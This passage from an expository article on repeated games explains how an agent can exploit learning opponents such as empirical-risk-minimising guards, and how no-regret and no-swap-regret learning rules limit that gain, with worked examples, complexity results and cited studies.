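| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Covers L | Takes R | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 1, δ | Covers R | Takes L | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 2δ | Rests | Takes R | 0 |
| 4 | −1, 1, 3δ | Covers R | Takes L | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 4δ | Rests | Takes R | 0 |
| 6 | −1, 1, 5δ | Covers R | Takes L | 1 |

In round 3, the agent earns nothing by taking R, but this draws the guard to R for the next round, when the agent switches to L. The pattern then repeats. Over an even number of rounds T, the agent earns T/2 + 1, so the bonus can grow in proportion to the length of the game even if no payoff exceeds 1.

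The bonus also has no upper limit if the payoffs can be large. Suppose the agent has a third action, a raid, which earns it B and makes the guard lose B if she is resting. After two rounds of alternating, she rests, and the agent raids and collects B. An agent that announced its strategy could rarely raid, because she would rest only if the probability of a raid were below about δ/B. Raids would therefore earn it less than about δ per round on average, however large B was.

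In other games the agent gets no bonus. If one of the adversary's actions is always better for her than the others, she will choose it whatever the agent has done before, and the agent can do no better than play its best reply to that action.

A shortsighted agent, which takes the best available payoff in every round, may also do badly. In another example, such an agent earns 1 per round because its opponent never has a reason to change her action. If the agent instead alternates with a move that earns it nothing, she changes her action and it earns B in the other rounds. The bonus is still close to zero, since an agent that announced it would choose its moves by a nearly even coin toss would also average about B/2.

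Alternating works in these games, but Ahmadi and colleagues prove that short cycles can fail completely. In their construction, the agent wins a prize only if both players choose an action called Done in the same round. The adversary chooses Done only when the scores of her other actions are all exactly zero. The agent's other four actions change those scores by 11, 13, 17 and 19, so it has to play them 4,199, 3,553, 2,717 and 2,431 times to balance the scores, and can't win the prize before round 12,901. If it plays Done any earlier, she counts the prize she would have lost against that action and never chooses it. After one pass through a short cycle that includes Done, the agent can therefore never win the prize.

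### Finding the best sequence

Since a count-based learner ignores the order of past moves, the agent's planner can largely ignore it too. Let V(c) be the most the agent can have earned after playing each action i exactly cᵢ times. If f is the learner's rule and c − i means the same counts with one fewer i, then

V(c) = max over i of { V(c − i) + u₁(i, f(c − i)) }.

The planner fills in this table from small counts to large and picks the best entry with T moves in total. With three actions and 25 rounds, it considers 3,276 sets of counts instead of 847 billion sequences. The table grows roughly as T to the power of the number of actions, so the method suits games with few actions.

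If the learner remembers only the last m rounds, the planner has to know which move she is about to forget. It therefore tracks the last m moves in order. There are kᵐ such histories if the agent has k actions, which is manageable only for short memories. For other cases, Ahmadi and colleagues give three approximations, which assume that the agent's payoffs lie between 0 and some maximum H:

- *Alternate blocks.* Divide the game into blocks of m rounds. In the best possible sequence, either the odd or the even blocks earn at least half the total. The agent can match this by using one block to fill her memory and the next to profit from it. The computation is polynomial in m if the number of actions is fixed.
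- *A repeated sequence.* Search all sequences of about m/ε rounds for the one that earns the most after its first m rounds, then repeat it. This earns at least (1 − ε)(OPT − mH), where OPT is the best possible total.
- *The best cycle.* Draw a graph whose nodes are the learner's possible memories, and find the cycle with the highest average payoff. Repeating it costs the agent at most an amount proportional to kᵐH, however long the game lasts.

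The agent may not know which rule the learner follows. If it has a list of N candidates, it can compute a good plan of 2m rounds for each, try all the plans, and increasingly choose those that do well. This guarantees half the best possible total minus an amount that grows as √(NmT), and the agent doesn't have to identify the rule. The guarantee requires a "blank" action that gives both players zero, so that playing it m times has the same effect as clearing the learner's memory.

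### Why large games are hard

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, for ERM, no fast method works for every game unless P = NP, even if the games are zero-sum. They do this by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause can be satisfied in three ways.

In a puzzle with three variables, the agent has two actions for each variable, one that sets it to true and one that sets it to false, plus an action called Done. The adversary has one action for each variable, one for each clause, and Done. The game lasts four rounds, and the agent wins an enormous prize from the adversary if both choose Done in the same round. If the agent spends three rounds setting variables, the adversary's scores are as follows.

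| Adversary's action | Score after three rounds |
|---|---|
| Done | −3 |
| A variable the agent has set once | −4 |
| A variable the agent has set more than once | −2 or higher |
| A clause the agent has satisfied | −4 or lower |
| A clause the agent has not satisfied | 0 |

Done has the highest score only if the agent has set every variable exactly once and satisfied every clause, so a planner that could always find the prize would solve the puzzle. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help, because the prize is much larger than all the other payoffs combined. Putting many copies of this game into one table also rules out getting within T^α of the best total for any fixed α below 1. The researchers leave open whether the problem is still hard when payoffs are integers that are small compared with the number of rounds.

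Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, had proved a weaker result for the same learner. Their games are not zero-sum, and finding the best sequence is hard because it requires distinguishing a total of T from a total of T − 1. Later results cover *multiplicative weights*, a rule that randomises and gradually shifts probability towards actions that would have done well. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) shows that, in general-sum games, fast planners must sometimes fall short of the optimum by an amount proportional to T. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended this to every *mean-based* learner, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose past total is well below another's. Their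 result holds even if the agent may randomise in every round.

These are worst-case results. In a small game, the agent can still compute the best sequence exactly, so the results give the adversary little protection.

### The bonus in random games

To see how large the bonus usually is, Ahmadi and colleagues generated 500 games for each setting, with payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and computed the best sequence against ERM in each game. They varied the number of actions in games of 25 rounds, and the number of rounds in games with three actions.

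The average bonus was always low in general-sum games and much larger in zero-sum games. It grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds in both. Adding actions raised it in zero-sum games but made little difference in general-sum games. The researchers suggest that larger general-sum games offer more outcomes that suit both players, which an agent can reach without deception.

They also point out that ERM is deterministic, so the agent can predict her move, and with more actions it is more likely to have a very good reply. The agent had the same advantage over the ERM guard in the two-route game. The experiments don't show how much of the bonus came from luring her and how much from predicting her.

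### Denying the agent a gain in zero-sum games

A learner's *regret* is what her best single action would have earned over the whole game, minus what she actually earned. A rule is *no-regret* if her average regret per round approaches zero as the game gets longer, whatever the agent does. ERM fails this test because, in the two-route game, a guard using ERM never stops the agent, though covering either route throughout would have stopped the agent half the time. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that every deterministic rule fails, because an opponent who can predict each choice can make it the wrong one.

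Multiplicative weights meets this condition because, with k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a well-tuned version has an average regret of at most 2√(ln k / T) over T rounds. In the two-route game, this bound limits the agent's success rate to 67% over 100 rounds and 52% over 10,000.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that in any zero-sum game, the agent's average gain over V against a no-regret learner shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. The large bonuses in random zero-sum games would therefore fade if the opponent replaced ERM with a no-regret rule. Planning would also become easy. According to Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, an agent that plays its best reply to her current mixed strategy in each round falls short of the best possible sequence's total payoff by at most her total regret.

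### Why low regret is not always enough

In non-zero-sum games, the agent can still exploit many no-regret learners. Deng and colleagues give the following example, in which we can set the learner's small payoff for Top and Left to 0.1.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The agent would like to play Bottom against Right. But if it announced that it would play Bottom more than half the time, the opponent would choose Middle. The Stackelberg value is 0.

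Now let the agent play Top for 50 rounds and then Bottom for 50. ERM shows the pattern most simply, and Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan works against mean-based learners in general:

1. In rounds 1 to 50 the learner plays Left, and the agent earns nothing. By the end, her scores are 5 for Left, −50 for Middle and 0 for Right.
2. In rounds 51 to 56 the agent plays Bottom. She stays with Left until its score falls below zero.
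3. In rounds 57 to 100 she plays Right, and the agent earns 2 each time. Middle would now be her best reply, but its score hasn't yet recovered from the first half.

The agent earns 88 in total. The learner ends up with −1, and no single action would have earned her more than 0, so her regret is only 1. From her overall results, she would have little reason to think anything had gone wrong.

Her mistake shows up only if she examines the rounds in which she played Right. Choosing Middle in those 44 rounds would have earned her 44 more. *Swap regret* measures this kind of loss. It is the total she would have gained by replacing each of her actions with whichever action would have done best in the rounds when she used it. Her swap regret is 45.

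If the opponent's learning rule makes her average swap regret shrink to zero, the agent can't average more than V in the long run. In the rounds where she played some action b, the agent used each of its actions with some frequency, and these frequencies form a mixture. With no swap regret, b is a best reply to that mixture. The agent could therefore have announced the mixture and received the same average payoff, which can't be more than V. This is true for each of her actions, so the agent's average over the whole game can't be more than V either.

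*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that, conversely, if some sequence of payoffs gives a rule a swap regret of R, there is a game in which the agent earns R/2 more than T · V against that rule. In this game, the agent's payoff is half of what the learner would gain from swapping her actions. An announced strategy earns the agent nothing, because a learner who best-responds can't gain from a swap.

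### Being hard to deceive

These results suggest that an adversary needs only a no-regret rule as a precaution in a zero-sum game or one where she has only two actions, but that in other games she should keep a separate record for each of her own actions. Had she done this in the example, she would have started a new record when she switched to Right, and Middle would soon have looked better.

Low swap regret takes longer to achieve than low ordinary regret. The standard guarantees imply that an adversary with ten actions needs roughly ten times as many rounds to reach the same average. Even a small average swap regret can leave the agent a large profit. In one of Hartline's examples, the agent earns 1 when the adversary makes a mistake that lowers her payoff by only 0.01. An average swap regret of 0.005 therefore lets the agent earn up to ½ per round, although V is zero. The guarantees are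 also of little use to a guard who will be attacked once, since she has no earlier rounds to learn from.

A profit for the agent does not always mean a loss for the learner. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (Overman, 2026) gives an example in which one of the agent's two actions earns nothing but teaches the learner to make a choice that lets the agent profit from the other action. In one version, the agent should spend the first 20% of the game teaching, which earns it 0.55 per unit of time, compared with 0.50 from any constant strategy. The agent would earn the Stackelberg value of 1 if the learner best-responded to an announced strategy, so teaching here speeds up a slow learner but does not beat the Stackelberg value.

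*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares learning rules by how much they earn the learner against agents with different goals, each of which plays its best sequence of moves. The paper proves that no other rule can do at least as well as a no-swap-regret rule against every such agent and substantially better against some. In certain games, another rule does outperform multiplicative weights in this way. The paper also notes that both players can sometimes benefit if the learner uses a rule that the agent can manipulate, as happens in some contracts between an employer and a worker.

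The protection can fail in more complicated settings. Mansour and colleagues show that if the learner has a private type, using a separate no-swap-regret rule for each type may not be enough. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), the learner can't guarantee low regret against every sequence of moves when the players have limited budgets, though she can still prevent manipulation.

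Learners who would each be safe alone may also be vulnerable as a group. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen if the learners randomise independently, even if each has low swap regret. The paper gives rules that protect the whole group, but these require the learners to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. It also proves that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient set of no-regret rules can protect the group in every game.
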